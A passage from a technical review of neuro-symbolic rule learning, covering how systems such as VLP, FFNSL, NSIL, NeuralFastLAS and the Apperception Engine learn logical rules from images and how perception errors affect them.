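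### Models that choose the vocabulary or write the rules

In NeSyGPT, people still decide that a card has a rank and a suit. The system in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, called VLP, leaves the vocabulary to the model. It starts with 12 or 20 images, half of which fit a hidden concept. A vision-language model lists the objects, properties and actions that seem relevant, then describes each image using only the words on its list. A search program combines these words with operators such as "and", "not" and "there is an object that is …". For one set of photographs it returned

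```
(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)
```

which is true if the image contains something round.

The search ensures that every program can run and counts how many labelled images each one classifies correctly. It does not check whether the model's descriptions are correct. Across five datasets, average accuracy was 5.5 to 13.5 percentage points higher with VLP than when the same model stated a rule directly, depending on which of five models was used. When the researchers gave each model its own symbolic descriptions and asked it to write the rule without the search, none did better on average than with direct prompting, so the gain comes from the search.

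VLP picks the program with the highest accuracy on the labelled images and uses a program's prior probability only to break ties. Unlike ILASP, it does not weigh the length of a rule against the examples the rule gets wrong, so it will adopt a more complicated program to fit a single wrong label. One of the datasets, Bongard-OpenWorld, contained many labelling errors, and VLP did worse there than direct prompting for two of the five models. VLP had produced programs consistent with the faulty labels.

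The vocabulary can also fail. One model listed "small" and "large" for a task that depended on size, but often left them out when describing the objects. Another produced malformed descriptions in about 13% of cases on one dataset. In a third case, the search relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to separate the example images but were unrelated to the concept. Accuracy rose by 13.3% after both words were deleted.

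Language models can also write answer-set rules themselves, with a solver to test them. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) started with programs of 56 to 72 rules that answer questions about images. They deleted all rules that mention a certain predicate and asked a language model to restore them using ten examples. The solver runs each suggestion and reports syntax errors and wrong answers, which the model can try to fix. One faulty suggestion allowed the program to confirm an object's attributes only if the object was burnt. A new rule enters the program only if the program still answers all previously solved examples correctly.

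With Gemini 3 Pro, the restored programs answered at least 98.9% of test questions about photographs and all of those about synthetic scenes. For questions about transit maps, the average ranged from 86% to 100%, depending on the missing predicate. Eiter and colleagues used correct facts about every image, so these tests involved no perception errors. If an image were misread, a correct rule could fail the solver's check, and the language model would have to change it. ILASP could instead leave the misread example unexplained and incur the penalty.

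*Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) tests each rule with an image network that is still being trained. Llama 4 Maverick, a vision-language model, receives three 4×4 Sudoku boards made of small images and proposes one logical rule, using only five predicates supplied by people, such as "same row" and "same value". A parser checks the rule's grammar. The system then turns the rule into a logic tensor network, which computes a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and trains it together with an image encoder to separate valid from invalid boards. If the AUC is below 0.95, Llama receives the score and tries again, up to 20 times.

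The loop found a correct rule for boards made of digits, Latin letters or Japanese characters, but only an incomplete one for boards made of clothing images. The score can be low either because the rule is wrong or because the encoder misreads the images. The rule for Latin letters was correct but scored 0.90, so applying the threshold strictly would have rejected it. Afshari and colleagues confirmed by logical analysis that the three successful rules were equivalent to the intended one. They had used a correct rule written by hand to choose the encoder's settings, which gave the system some indirect help.

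### How reliably current models read images

Perception is a weak point of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, more than half of them with images. A language model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and a second model attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

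The exam exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary images, since its designers kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Even so, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of all tasks correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model must answer four closely related questions correctly, four times each. By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 3.1 percentage points on vision tasks, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

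Wrong answers rarely came with a warning that could be used to lower a penalty. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models did this when they were right, so these signs of doubt may not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

An alternative is to ask the same question several times and lower the penalty when the answers differ. This would catch some errors, but not those where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Asking a second model would help less than one might hope, because different models tended to fail on the same questions.

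Other tests from 2026 give lower figures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly within three tries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. In July, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 9 of 85 answers right (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced those six.

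Reading a playing card is much easier than these tasks: BLIP reached 98% after one labelled image of each card. Rules that depend on how many objects there are, or on which one is left of another, rely on the facts that current models most often get wrong.

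## How much perception error can rule learning survive?

A rule learner can return correct rules even when most of its examples contain misread images, as long as the misreadings vary. If the network keeps making the same mistake, the learner tends to learn rules that reflect it. Both outcomes follow from the score that ILASP and FastLAS minimise, and the FFNSL experiments come close to showing the boundary between them.

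### When the correct rules win

Let H be the correct hypothesis and R a rival. Examples that both cover add nothing to either score, and examples that neither covers add the same penalties to both. That leaves the lengths and the examples that only one of the two covers. H has the lower score if

(total penalty of examples only H covers) − (total penalty of examples only R covers) > length of H − length of R

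Apart from ties, the learner returns H only if this holds against every rival in the search space.

In the card game, one rival to H is the program in which the highest card wins whatever its suit. ILASP returned that program in one run with unfamiliar cards. It has 7 atoms and H, the correct program, has 17, so H scores better only if its total penalty is lower by more than 10. If penalties are near 100, fitting one more trick than the rival is enough. If every penalty is 10, fitting one more trick gives a tie and fitting two more is enough. The result therefore depends mostly on which program fits more of the examples, and little on length.

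Scattered errors rarely favour one particular rival. Suppose that 10 of 104 tricks have correct symbols, the other 94 have symbols unrelated to the real cards, and H and R each give the recorded winner in a quarter of those 94, independently of each other. Each then covers about 18 of the 94 tricks that the other misses, and these two counts typically differ by about 6 in either direction. A rival that fails on all 10 correct tricks is unlikely to make up the difference. A rival that fails on only 3 of them would beat H by chance more than a quarter of the time, if penalties and lengths are equal. The more rivals of this second kind the language bias allows, the more likely it is that one of them beats H.

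Consistent errors do not average out. Suppose a network reads every case of bacterial spot, a plant disease, as black rot. If bacterial spot causes poor harvests, the correct rule names a symbol that the network never outputs, so it covers none of these harvests, while a rule that names black rot covers all of them. More data only strengthens the support for the false rule, unless the data also include real cases of black rot with good harvests. The system will predict well for as long as the network keeps making the mistake, because the error in the rule cancels the error in perception, but a farmer who read the rule would treat the wrong disease.

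The learner can adopt a false rule even if the network makes the mistake only some of the time, because a hypothesis can contain both the true rule and the false one. Including the false rule adds only a few literals, and it improves the hypothesis's score once the misread examples it explains outweigh those literals and any examples it gets wrong.

NeSyGPT's rules for CLEVR-Hans fit this pattern. When Cunnington and colleagues doubled the number of examples from 250 to 500 with the weaker version of BLIP, the rules' accuracy rose only from 83.1% to 83.3%. If the errors had been scattered, the extra examples should have helped more.

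### The FFNSL experiments

Cunnington and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images, then shifted the images in a growing share of the rule learner's examples, from none to all. They scored the learned rules on correct symbols, so the results in this section measure only the quality of the rules.

For the card game, ILASP learned rules from 104 tricks from eight simulated games, and the researchers tested the rules on 1,001 other tricks. They replaced the ordinary cards with a Batman deck or a Captain America deck. Three harder, "adversarial" decks showed each card against a background of ordinary cards, which the network could mistake for the card in play.

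The other tasks used FastLAS. In the Sudoku task, it learned what makes a grid invalid from 320 partly filled grids, and the shift rotated the handwritten digits by 90 degrees. In the crop task, it learned to predict one of three levels of yield from a plant's species, disease and location. This task paired real photographs with synthetic yields, and the shift was a filter that changed the photographs' colours. In the last task, it learned to sort 67 kinds of indoor scene into five groups, such as "store" and "home". The researchers blurred these photographs, changed their colours and turned them upside down.

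| Task | Rules held up until this share of examples was shifted | Effect of confidence-based penalties, compared with constant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | about 90% | More accurate on two of five decks, with EDL-GEN only |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | about 80% | More accurate |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | about 95% | More accurate |
| Crop yield | about 90% | Similar accuracy, shorter rules with EDL-GEN |
| Indoor scenes | about 50% | More accurate within a time limit |

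Beyond these points, the drop in accuracy varied. On the plain Batman and Captain America decks, the rules were still between about 70% and 100% accurate when more than 90% of the tricks were shifted. On the adversarial Captain America deck, accuracy fell to around 40% when nearly all the tricks were shifted. Rules at that level are barely more useful than always naming player 1, which would have been right in 38.6% of the test tricks.

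The scene task probably failed earlier because its rules are less general. Every trick in the card game is evidence about the same three rules, so even a few correctly perceived tricks help a lot. The scene task needs a separate rule for each of the 67 scenes, and an image that the network classifies as a bookstore gives no evidence about classrooms. The 50% figure is also less certain than the others, because the researchers ran this experiment only once and stopped FastLAS after ten minutes. It reached that limit from 30% shift onwards with constant penalties, and from 80% with confidence-based penalties. In those runs it returned the best hypothesis it had found, which may not have had the lowest possible score.

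A narrow search space did not always help. For the 4×4 grids, Cunnington and colleagues also tried a version without ready-made facts about rows, columns and blocks. At 90% and 100% shift, it beat the versions that had those facts. The researchers attribute this to FastLAS having more alternatives, which let it find rules that accommodated the misread digits. When the facts were available, the search space contained mainly rules that did very well or very badly, with few in between.

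### Why 90% shifted does not mean 90% wrong

A network still reads some shifted images correctly, so the shift percentages in the table are not error rates. In the crop task, EDL-GEN recognised 83.1% of ordinary images and 31.8% of recoloured ones, so at 90% shift it would read about 37% of all images correctly. In the scene task, the figures were 87.0% and 11.2%, which gives about 49% at 50% shift. The two tasks are therefore closer than the table suggests.

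Some misread tricks still give the rule learner correct examples. When at least 95% of tricks were shifted, Cunnington and colleagues found that the share of faulty examples was smaller than the share of shifted tricks.

The remaining tricks with only familiar cards matter most. At 90% shift, there were still about 10 of these among the 104 tricks, and the network read them almost perfectly. Ten tricks were also enough for ILASP to learn the correct rules in the later NeSyGPT experiments. The FFNSL result can therefore be read as showing that ten reliable tricks can outweigh more than ninety doubtful ones if the doubtful ones are inconsistent with one another. At 95% shift, only about five reliable tricks are left, and the card rules started to fail at around that level.

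### Too many kings

The clearest failure came with the adversarial Captain America deck. To find out why, Cunnington and colleagues checked how often ILASP learned that a higher card of the right suit beats a lower one. In 50 runs at 95% shift, with a constant penalty for every example, ILASP learned this rule 24% of the time with the softmax network and 72% of the time with EDL-GEN.

The softmax network produced fewer faulty examples than EDL-GEN, but its errors were more alike. It read nearly 60% of all cards as kings, while EDL-GEN spread its predictions more evenly over the ranks.

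If each card independently has a 60% chance of being a king, 82% of tricks contain at least two kings, so there is usually no single highest card. The real winner appeared to hold a higher card than the other players in only 9% of the softmax examples, compared with 19% for EDL-GEN. The remaining examples provided little evidence that rank mattered. The part of the program about suits was less affected, and ILASP learned it about equally often with either network.

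Low accuracy and misplaced confidence were not enough by themselves to cause this failure. On the plain Captain America deck, the softmax network was confidently wrong about most cards, and it again read many of them as the same value (45% as tens). But the real winner still appeared to hold the highest card in 35% of the examples, close to the 37% with EDL-GEN, and ILASP learned much better rules. For this task, preserving which card is higher matters more than identifying each card correctly.

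Better perception removes the problem more directly than any choice of penalties. After fine-tuning on one image of each card in the adversarial deck, BLIP read 99.9% of the cards correctly, though the deck was no longer unfamiliar to it.

Clustered errors also do more damage than random ones outside rule learning. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that infers a person's goal from the first half of a sequence of actions. With correct action labels, it named the goal in 77.5% of cases. When a recognition network supplied the labels, 17.9% of them were wrong and accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points, and replacing 30% lowered it by 6.3. The network tends to confuse similar-looking actions, and it can do so several times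 in one sequence.

Soleimani and colleagues measured the effect on a finished system, so their figures don't apply to rule learning. Their results still suggest that tests with randomly flipped labels, like the 2018 ILASP experiments, overestimate how well a learner will handle a real network's errors.

### When confidence-based penalties help

To see what the network's confidence contributed, Cunnington and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same penalty for every example. They also calculated

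penalty ratio = total penalty of sound examples / total penalty of all examples

With constant penalties, this ratio is the share of sound examples. Confidence-based penalties can favour the correct rules only if they raise the ratio above that share, which requires lower confidence in faulty examples than in sound ones.

In the card game, softmax confidence left the ratio almost unchanged, which explains why it did not improve the rules. EDL-GEN's confidence raised the ratio, but on three of the five decks the rules were no better than with constant penalties. EDL-GEN still beat the softmax network on those decks because its predictions led to fewer faulty examples. Its confidence made a clear difference on the adversarial Captain America deck, where few examples supported the rank rule, so the extra weight on them mattered. The benefit shrank as the shift approached 100% and hardly any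 sound examples were left to favour.

Confidence-based penalties did best on Sudoku, where they beat constant penalties with both networks. Even the softmax network was less uniformly confident about rotated digits than about unfamiliar cards. On 4×4 grids, EDL-GEN recognised more digits than the softmax network but, oddly, produced more faulty examples. It did worse than the softmax network when penalties were constant, but better when they were based on confidence.

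In the crop task, EDL-GEN's confidence hardly affected the rules' accuracy but made them shorter. With constant penalties, FastLAS needed additional rules for particular diseases and locations to reach similar accuracy. In the scene task, confidence-based penalties helped FastLAS get closer to the best hypothesis within its ten-minute limit, though that advantage might disappear with unlimited time.

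### Was the comparison fair?

Cunnington and colleagues compared FFNSL with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with neural networks, both trained on the same softmax predictions. In the card game, these baselines needed 10,400 tricks to come close, a hundred times as many as ILASP. On 9×9 Sudoku they failed completely, even with 32,000 grids.

Much of this gap comes from background knowledge that people gave the rule learner. ILASP received a definition of `rank_higher`, so it did not have to learn that cards can be compared. The baseline network received the suits and rank values of the four cards and had to learn the comparisons from examples. FastLAS likewise received the row, column and block of each Sudoku cell.

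To check how much this mattered, the researchers gave a random forest three yes-or-no features for the 9×9 task, recording whether matching digits shared a row, a column or a block. The forest then did about as well as FFNSL. The features left it almost nothing to learn, since a grid is invalid exactly when at least one of them is true. But they came from the same misread digits, so logic-based learning is not the only kind that can tolerate perception errors.

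The 4×4 version without ready-made grid facts is better evidence for FFNSL. There, FFNSL had only each cell's coordinates and a predicate for checking whether two coordinates give the same result when divided by a small number, and it still beat the baselines. But people chose that predicate too, and it is a strong hint about how a Sudoku grid divides into blocks.

The robotics experiment in *CRAFT* (2026) suggests that a rule learner has no automatic advantage over other learners given the same vocabulary. It compared several learners, including Popper, an ILP system that searches for logic programs by learning from failed attempts. In new contexts, two of the other learners beat Popper by 0.075 and 0.064. However, the experiment tested only one configuration of Popper and did not control the random seed that affected its choice between equally good programs.

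### Harder tests from 2026

Several newer studies have tested rule learning on imperfect symbols, but they do not replicate FFNSL because they use learners other than ILASP and FastLAS. The most informative is *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026), which varied the quality of perception and recorded which rules Popper could still find. Its network learned to describe scenes of coloured objects from training sets in which between 1% and 100% of the images were labelled.

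With 1% of the labels, the network got 71.4% of shapes right but only 21.8% of colours. Popper still found the rule "contains a yellow sphere", but it ran out of time before finding "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which needed a network with about 82% colour accuracy. Popper failed to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" at 82% and found it at 89%, when the network also located objects more precisely.

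The second rule is much harder to learn than the first because it depends on more predictions being correct at once. If errors are independent, the weakest network gets both the shape and colour of a yellow sphere right about 16% of the time. It gets the size, shape and colour of two objects right in about 2% of scenes, so the correct rule has almost no examples to support it. The better network gets all six right in about 45% of scenes. An error rate that is tolerable for one rule can therefore be too high for another in the same domain.

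Tiwari and colleagues then fixed the network at 78.7% colour accuracy and tried five kinds of rule. Popper scored a perfect F1 on three of them, such as "a blue sphere and a yellow cube". These scores presumably describe the rules alone, since even a correct rule would misjudge some scenes when about a fifth of the colours are wrong. On the other two, "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", Popper scored zero even with perfectly correct symbols, so perception errors were not the cause. A decision tree also struggled with some rules when given correct symbols, scoring 1.0 on the counting rule but only 0.247 on the blue sphere and yellow cube.

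Imperfect perception can also cause the search to reject a correct rule, even without favouring a false one. *XLOG* (2026) used video data to learn when two people are meeting, a task similar to one in the 2018 ILASP tests. In a simple version, the search found the same rules whether closeness was determined by a trained network or a fixed geometric test. In a harder version, the rules had to identify the moments when a meeting began, and each training set contained only a handful. The network's closeness predictions covered fewer of these moments than the geometric test did, and in nine of ten training sets the search rejected the candidate rule for covering too few new examples. With so few examples, a few misses can be enough for the empty hypothesis to score better than the correct rule.

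The test closest to practical use is *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026), which learned rules for dangerous situations on runways from 300 incident reports and from images of normal airport traffic. A language model turned the reports into logical facts and a vision-language model did the same for the images, both using 13 predicates that experts had fixed. When Popper learned from all the facts at once, its rules scored an F1 of 50.8%. They raised almost no false alarms but found only about a third of the dangerous situations. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%.

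Wang and colleagues raised the score to 94.0% by filtering the examples before learning the final rules. They first paired each report with one image of normal traffic and discarded the pair if Popper found no rules that fitted it. They then added the surviving pairs one at a time, checking that some set of rules still fitted everything accepted so far. If none did, they removed individual examples until one did, or dropped the pair. Finally, they deleted any rule that covered fewer than a fifth as many dangerous cases as the best-supported rule.

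The test set had only 44 dangerous cases and 44 safe ones, and people had annotated its symbols by hand. As with FFNSL, the score therefore measures the rules but not perception errors during use. Unlike penalties, the filter accepts no contradictions, so it may discard a true but unusual report that conflicts with earlier ones, and the outcome can depend on the order in which the pairs arrive. The researchers add them in chronological order and try random orders if too many drop out. A mistake that the language model makes in every report would pass through the filter, because the resulting facts would all agree.

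## Can the network and the rules be learned together without labelled symbols?

FFNSL and NeSyGPT need people to label images of every symbol before rule learning starts. Other systems learn from the final labels alone. For example, given pairs of handwritten digits and the sum of each pair, they must learn both to recognize the digits and that the rule is addition. On small tasks like this one, they can match systems that receive labelled digits. But some training runs fail completely, and the search slows sharply as the number of candidate rules grows.

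The network and the rule learner depend on each other. An untrained network reads digits almost at random, so the rule learner receives mostly noise. The network in turn needs rules to improve, because the only way to turn a sum into a training signal for single digits is to work out which digits would give that sum. If the rules are wrong, the network trains towards the wrong digits.

*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) gives an example with images of a 1, a 2 and a 3, labelled 6. Even if the network reads every digit correctly, two candidate rules remain, since 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 × 2 × 3 both equal 6. If the network misreads the 1 as a 2, a program that multiplies only the last two digits also fits, and training the network with that program would not correct the mistake.

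### Choosing one reading per example

Dai and Muggleton's system, Meta_Abd, uses abduction, which means reasoning back from an observation to the facts that would explain it. Suppose a candidate program adds up three digits and the label is 6. Then no digit can be greater than 6. If the network classifies the first two digits as 2 and 3 with high confidence, the third must be 1, even if the network's prediction for that image is very uncertain.

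In each round, Meta_Abd proposes programs, works out which readings of the images would make each program give the right labels, and scores every combination of a program H and a reading z:

score(H, z) = P(H) × P(z | images)

P(H) falls with the square of the program's size. P(z | images) is the product of the network's probabilities for the digits in the reading. Meta_Abd keeps the combination of program and reading with the highest score, then trains the network using that reading as the digit labels. The next round starts from the improved network.

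Dai and Muggleton trained Meta_Abd on 3,000 sequences of two to five digits, labelled with either their sum or their product. The network learned to read 95.3% of digits correctly in the sum task and 97.7% in the product task. The learned programs are recursive, so they apply to sequences of any length. On sequences of 100 digits, Meta_Abd's sums were off by 6.6 on average, while a standard recurrent network's were off by 450, about the size of the sum itself.

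Meta_Abd can also learn a relation between images. In a sorting task, its network compared two digits at a time, without being told whether to learn "greater than" or "less than". The system first learned a definition of "sorted" from fewer than 20 sorted lists, then reused it to learn a sorting program. It put 91.8% of lists of five digits in the right order, compared with 88.3% for NeuralSort, a neural method with a built-in sorting operation.

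Choosing a single reading is the weak point, because early in training the network gives similar probabilities to many digits. The choice is then little better than a guess, but the network still trains on it. Dai and Muggleton found that training got stuck more often on sums than on products, because more readings fit a sum. Starting from a network trained on one labelled image of each digit raised the final accuracy in the sum task to 98.1%, even though that initial network was only 20% to 35% accurate.

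### Training on every reading that fits

NeurASP, a system from 2020, avoids the early guess by training on all the readings that fit the label. In its original form, people write the rules and only the network learns. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, use an answer-set solver to list the readings. For a sum of 3 there are four: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. If p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images, then

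P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0)

Training adjusts the network to increase the logarithm of this probability. Suppose the reading "1 and 2" currently has a probability of 0.06 and the other three have 0.01 each. "1 and 2" makes up two thirds of the total, so it gets two thirds of the weight in the adjustment, and the other readings share the rest. If "1 and 2" is wrong, later examples can still change these probabilities. Some labels have only one possible reading, since only two zeros add up to 0 and only two nines add up to 18.

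Rules can also correct a network's readings after training. Yang and colleagues trained a network on just 15 images of Sudoku puzzles, and it read only 15% of the test puzzles without a mistake. When they used a solver to find the most probable reading that obeyed the Sudoku rules and left the puzzle solvable, 71% were read correctly.

### How NSIL learns the rules as well

Cunnington and colleagues combined NeurASP with ILASP and FastLAS in the Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner (NSIL). It works as follows:

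1. The rule learner finds an initial set of rules. It has no evidence about the symbols yet, so the rules only have to make every label in the training data reachable, meaning that at least one combination of symbols gives that label. The network starts with random weights.
2. NeurASP trains the network for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data, using the current rules.
3. NSIL updates the penalties of a set of "corrective examples", and the rule learner uses them to find new rules.
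4. NSIL repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Corrective examples come in pairs, and each pair links one combination of symbols to one label. Rules satisfy the positive example if they give that label for those symbols, and the negative example if they don't. A rule set that gives a single answer can't satisfy both, so the example with the larger penalty has more influence. Two digits have 100 combinations and 19 possible sums, so there are 1,900 pairs.

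The penalties start at 0 and can rise to 100. NSIL computes them from two measures. The first is the miss rate, the percentage of training examples with a given label for which the whole system predicts some other label. NSIL divides it equally among the symbol combinations that give this label under the current rules. The second is the network's confidence. For each combination, NSIL takes the training examples with this label that the network reads as that combination, multiplies the confidences within each example, and averages the results. For a combination that currently gives the label,

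positive penalty = confidence

negative penalty = miss rate / number of combinations − confidence

and any result below 0 becomes 0. Other combinations keep their penalties from earlier rounds, adjusted by the new confidence if the network outputs them.

Cunnington and colleagues work through a case where the current rules are wrong and the system misses 95% of the pairs labelled 3. The rules give 3 for three combinations: 0 and 4, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. For the pairs labelled 3, the network outputs only "1 and 2", with 75% confidence.

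| Digits | Penalty if the new rules don't give 3 | Penalty if the new rules give 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 95 / 3 = 31.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 31.67 − 75 = −43.33, so 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 95 / 3 = 31.67 |

The new rules therefore score better if they still give 3 for 1 and 2 but no longer give it for the other combinations. Addition meets all three conditions. Once the rules are right, the same formulas protect them. With a miss rate of 5%, four correct combinations and a confidence of 98%, each positive penalty is 98 and each negative penalty is 0.

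The network's confidence is risky evidence because it comes from training with the current rules. If the network in the example had settled on "0 and 4", the calculation would have made that mistake just as hard to correct. The miss rate reduces this risk, since wrong rules usually fail to fit some of the labels.

NSIL needs both measures. Without the confidence, it took seven rounds to find the rules for E9P, the task in which the answer is the second digit, plus nine if the first digit is odd. On another task, with only two possible labels, the learned rules kept changing back and forth because one miss rate applied to many combinations. With only partial weight on the confidence, the rules for E9P became unstable after the fourth round.

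### How well NSIL works

Cunnington and colleagues repeated the sum and product tasks from the Meta_Abd paper. The middle column below comes from Dai and Muggleton's experiments, not from the NSIL comparison.

| | Meta_Abd | Meta_Abd with one labelled image per digit | NSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly, sum task | 95.3% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Average error, 10 digits | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
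| Average error, 100 digits | 6.59 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Digits read correctly, product task | 97.7% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

Ten labelled images close most of the gap in the sum task, so NSIL's main advantage there is that it doesn't need them.

The program that NSIL learned for the sum has two rules. If the list contains a single number, the first rule makes that number the result. Otherwise, the second rule adds the first two numbers and applies the program again to the shorter list. The program is correct for any length, so the remaining errors come from misread digits. At 98.4% accuracy, a sequence of 100 digits contains between one and two misread digits on average.

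To measure how the missing information affected accuracy, the researchers compared NSIL with NeurASP, which received the correct rules, and with FFNSL, which received labelled digits. The table shows how often each system gave the right final answer.

| Task and number of training pairs | NSIL | NeurASP | FFNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 24,000 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Addition, 2,400 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
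| Addition, 1,200 | 87.8% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| E9P, 1,200 | 95.1% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

Learning both parts together did not reduce accuracy when data was plentiful, but it lowered accuracy on addition by almost four percentage points with 5% of the data. NSIL often finds the addition rule in the first round, so corrective examples add little. If a network trained on few images then produces misleading confidences, the penalties can lead the rule learner away from the right rule and delay training.

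NSIL did better on E9P than on addition with the same number of pairs, even though E9P has more complicated rules. Cunnington and colleagues attribute this to E9P's more informative labels. Every E9P label except 9 determines the second digit exactly, whereas a sum of 9 fits ten different pairs of digits.

The most demanding test was the Hitting Set problem, which also underlies NeSyGPT's plant task. The problem is to decide whether a limited number of elements can be chosen so that every set contains at least one of them. With a limit of two elements, the answer is yes for {1}, {1, 3}, {4}, because 1 and 4 are enough, and no for {1}, {2, 3}, {4}. The elements appeared as images, and the 1,502 training examples had only yes-or-no labels. Meta_Abd can't learn the choice rules and constraints that the intended program uses.

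NSIL learned a correct program and answered 99.6% of the test questions correctly when the elements were handwritten digits. With images of clothing, it answered 87.5% correctly, and the network classified 89.7% of the images correctly. The program can also list the hitting sets, although none appeared in the training labels. The lists were nearly perfect for digits but contained more errors for clothing, because the network misclassified more of the images.

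### What the joint search costs

For their main E9P experiment, Cunnington and colleagues gave the rule learner five candidate relations: addition, equality, "even", "not even" and "plus nine". They then added more relations.

| Candidate relations | Time until NSIL found the correct rules |
|---|---|
| The original five | 475 seconds |
| Also subtraction, multiplication and division | 548 seconds |
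| Also "plus one" to "plus eight", but not the three operations above | 881 seconds |
| All of these | 57,869 seconds (16 hours) |

NSIL found the correct rules in the second round every time, so the amount of network training was the same and the additional 16 hours must have gone into the symbolic work. An early mistake also adds time. On the Hitting Set task with clothing images, NSIL needed about two minutes when the first rules were correct and 12 to 15 minutes when it had to search again.

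NeuralFastLAS avoids the repeated search. Charalambous, Aspis and Russo (2023), in *NeuralFastLAS*, start by building one reduced set of candidate rules with the methods of FastLAS, considering every possible reading of each example. They discard a rule if it contradicts all possible readings of some example. The network then trains with all the remaining rules at once and learns a probability for each rule. The true rule can explain every label, while most wrong rules can explain only some, so the true rule's probability tends to rise and the others gradually lose their influence. Only after training does a solver choose the final rules, by minimising

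(number of examples × length of H) + sum over examples of −log P(best reading that fits H)

Adding a literal is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the best readings about 2.7 times as probable on average. NeuralFastLAS requires every example to have a reading that fits, so it can't set aside an example as mislabelled, as ILASP can.

Charalambous and colleagues prove that the reduced set always contains a correct hypothesis, and that the solver will find one if the network is almost perfect. The second result has little practical use because, with 100 examples and a rule of three literals, the network would have to give the true symbols a probability within about e⁻³⁰⁰ of 1. In the experiments, the system found the correct rules with networks far less accurate than that.

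The experiments used formulas with three digits, a, b and c, as well as E9P. Each entry gives the average accuracy over ten runs and the average training time.

| Task | Meta_Abd | NSIL | NeuralFastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 33.0%, 245 min | 8.0%, 18 min | 96.3%, 0.8 min |
| a × b + c | 93.8%, 32 min | 86.4%, 47 min | 96.5%, 1.7 min |
| a × b × c | 94.5%, 53 min | 96.2%, 25 min | 96.8%, 7.2 min |
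| E9P | cannot learn it | 79.9%, 14 min | 97.7%, 0.3 min |

NSIL failed on a + b + c because it has to pick rules before the network has learned anything. Many other formulas, such as a × a + b, can also produce every label from 0 to 27. NSIL picked one of these, and the network trained to fit it read only 12% of digits correctly, hardly better than chance. Meta_Abd's accuracy on the same task ranged from 2.6% to 82.0% across runs. NSIL's E9P results also varied widely. Most runs were about as accurate as NeuralFastLAS, but a few got stuck with the wrong rules, which lowered the average.

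With more candidate relations, NeuralFastLAS took between 3 and 28 minutes, while NSIL and Meta_Abd did not finish within 24 hours. NSIL's result on E9P is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where it found the correct rules in 402 seconds with a very similar set of candidates. Two differences may explain part of the discrepancy: Cunnington and colleagues measured only the time until the rules were correct, and in some runs they dropped corrective examples with low penalties.

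NeuralFastLAS is faster partly because it handles a narrower range of problems. Like FastLAS, it can't learn recursive rules, so it can't learn a general rule for summing sequences of arbitrary length.

### Putting the network inside the logic program

The Apperception Engine uses a single solver to find the network and the rules together, instead of alternating between them. *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) uses a binary neural network, in which every weight and activation is 0 or 1. A node is active if at least half of its inputs match its weights. Because the weights and activations are discrete, the network can be written as an answer-set program and combined with the program that searches for rules.

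The engine doesn't need final labels either. It receives a sequence of observations and searches for a short theory of how they change. It could assign the same symbol to every image, leaving no change to explain, so the score also favours symbols that cover few different images.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the score with the sequence ababab, where a and b can each appear as two different bit patterns. A theory with two alternating symbols has a length of 5, and each of the six observations adds 1 because its symbol covers two patterns, for a total of 11. A theory with one symbol has a length of 1, but each observation adds 2 because the symbol covers all four patterns, for a total of 13. The theory with two symbols is better because its total is lower, and the gap grows as the sequence gets longer.

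The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine used 17 noisy images of 20 × 20 pixels and the player's moves to learn rules for how the man and the blocks move. Evans and colleagues proved these rules correct for boards of any size with any number of blocks. They allowed 48 hours for each sequence. They also gave the engine the positions of the grid squares, which they describe as substantial help.

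For sequences of handwritten digits, they used a network already trained to read digits, and the engine chose among the network's plausible readings. One sequence had five groups of three digits, each beginning and ending with 1, while the middle digit counted up from 0 to 4. The network rated the last image more likely to be a 6 than a 1, but the engine chose 1 because no comparably simple theory would produce a 6 there. Cunnington and colleagues see the restriction to binary networks as the method's main limitation, because such networks are still relatively small.

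### Faster training in 2026

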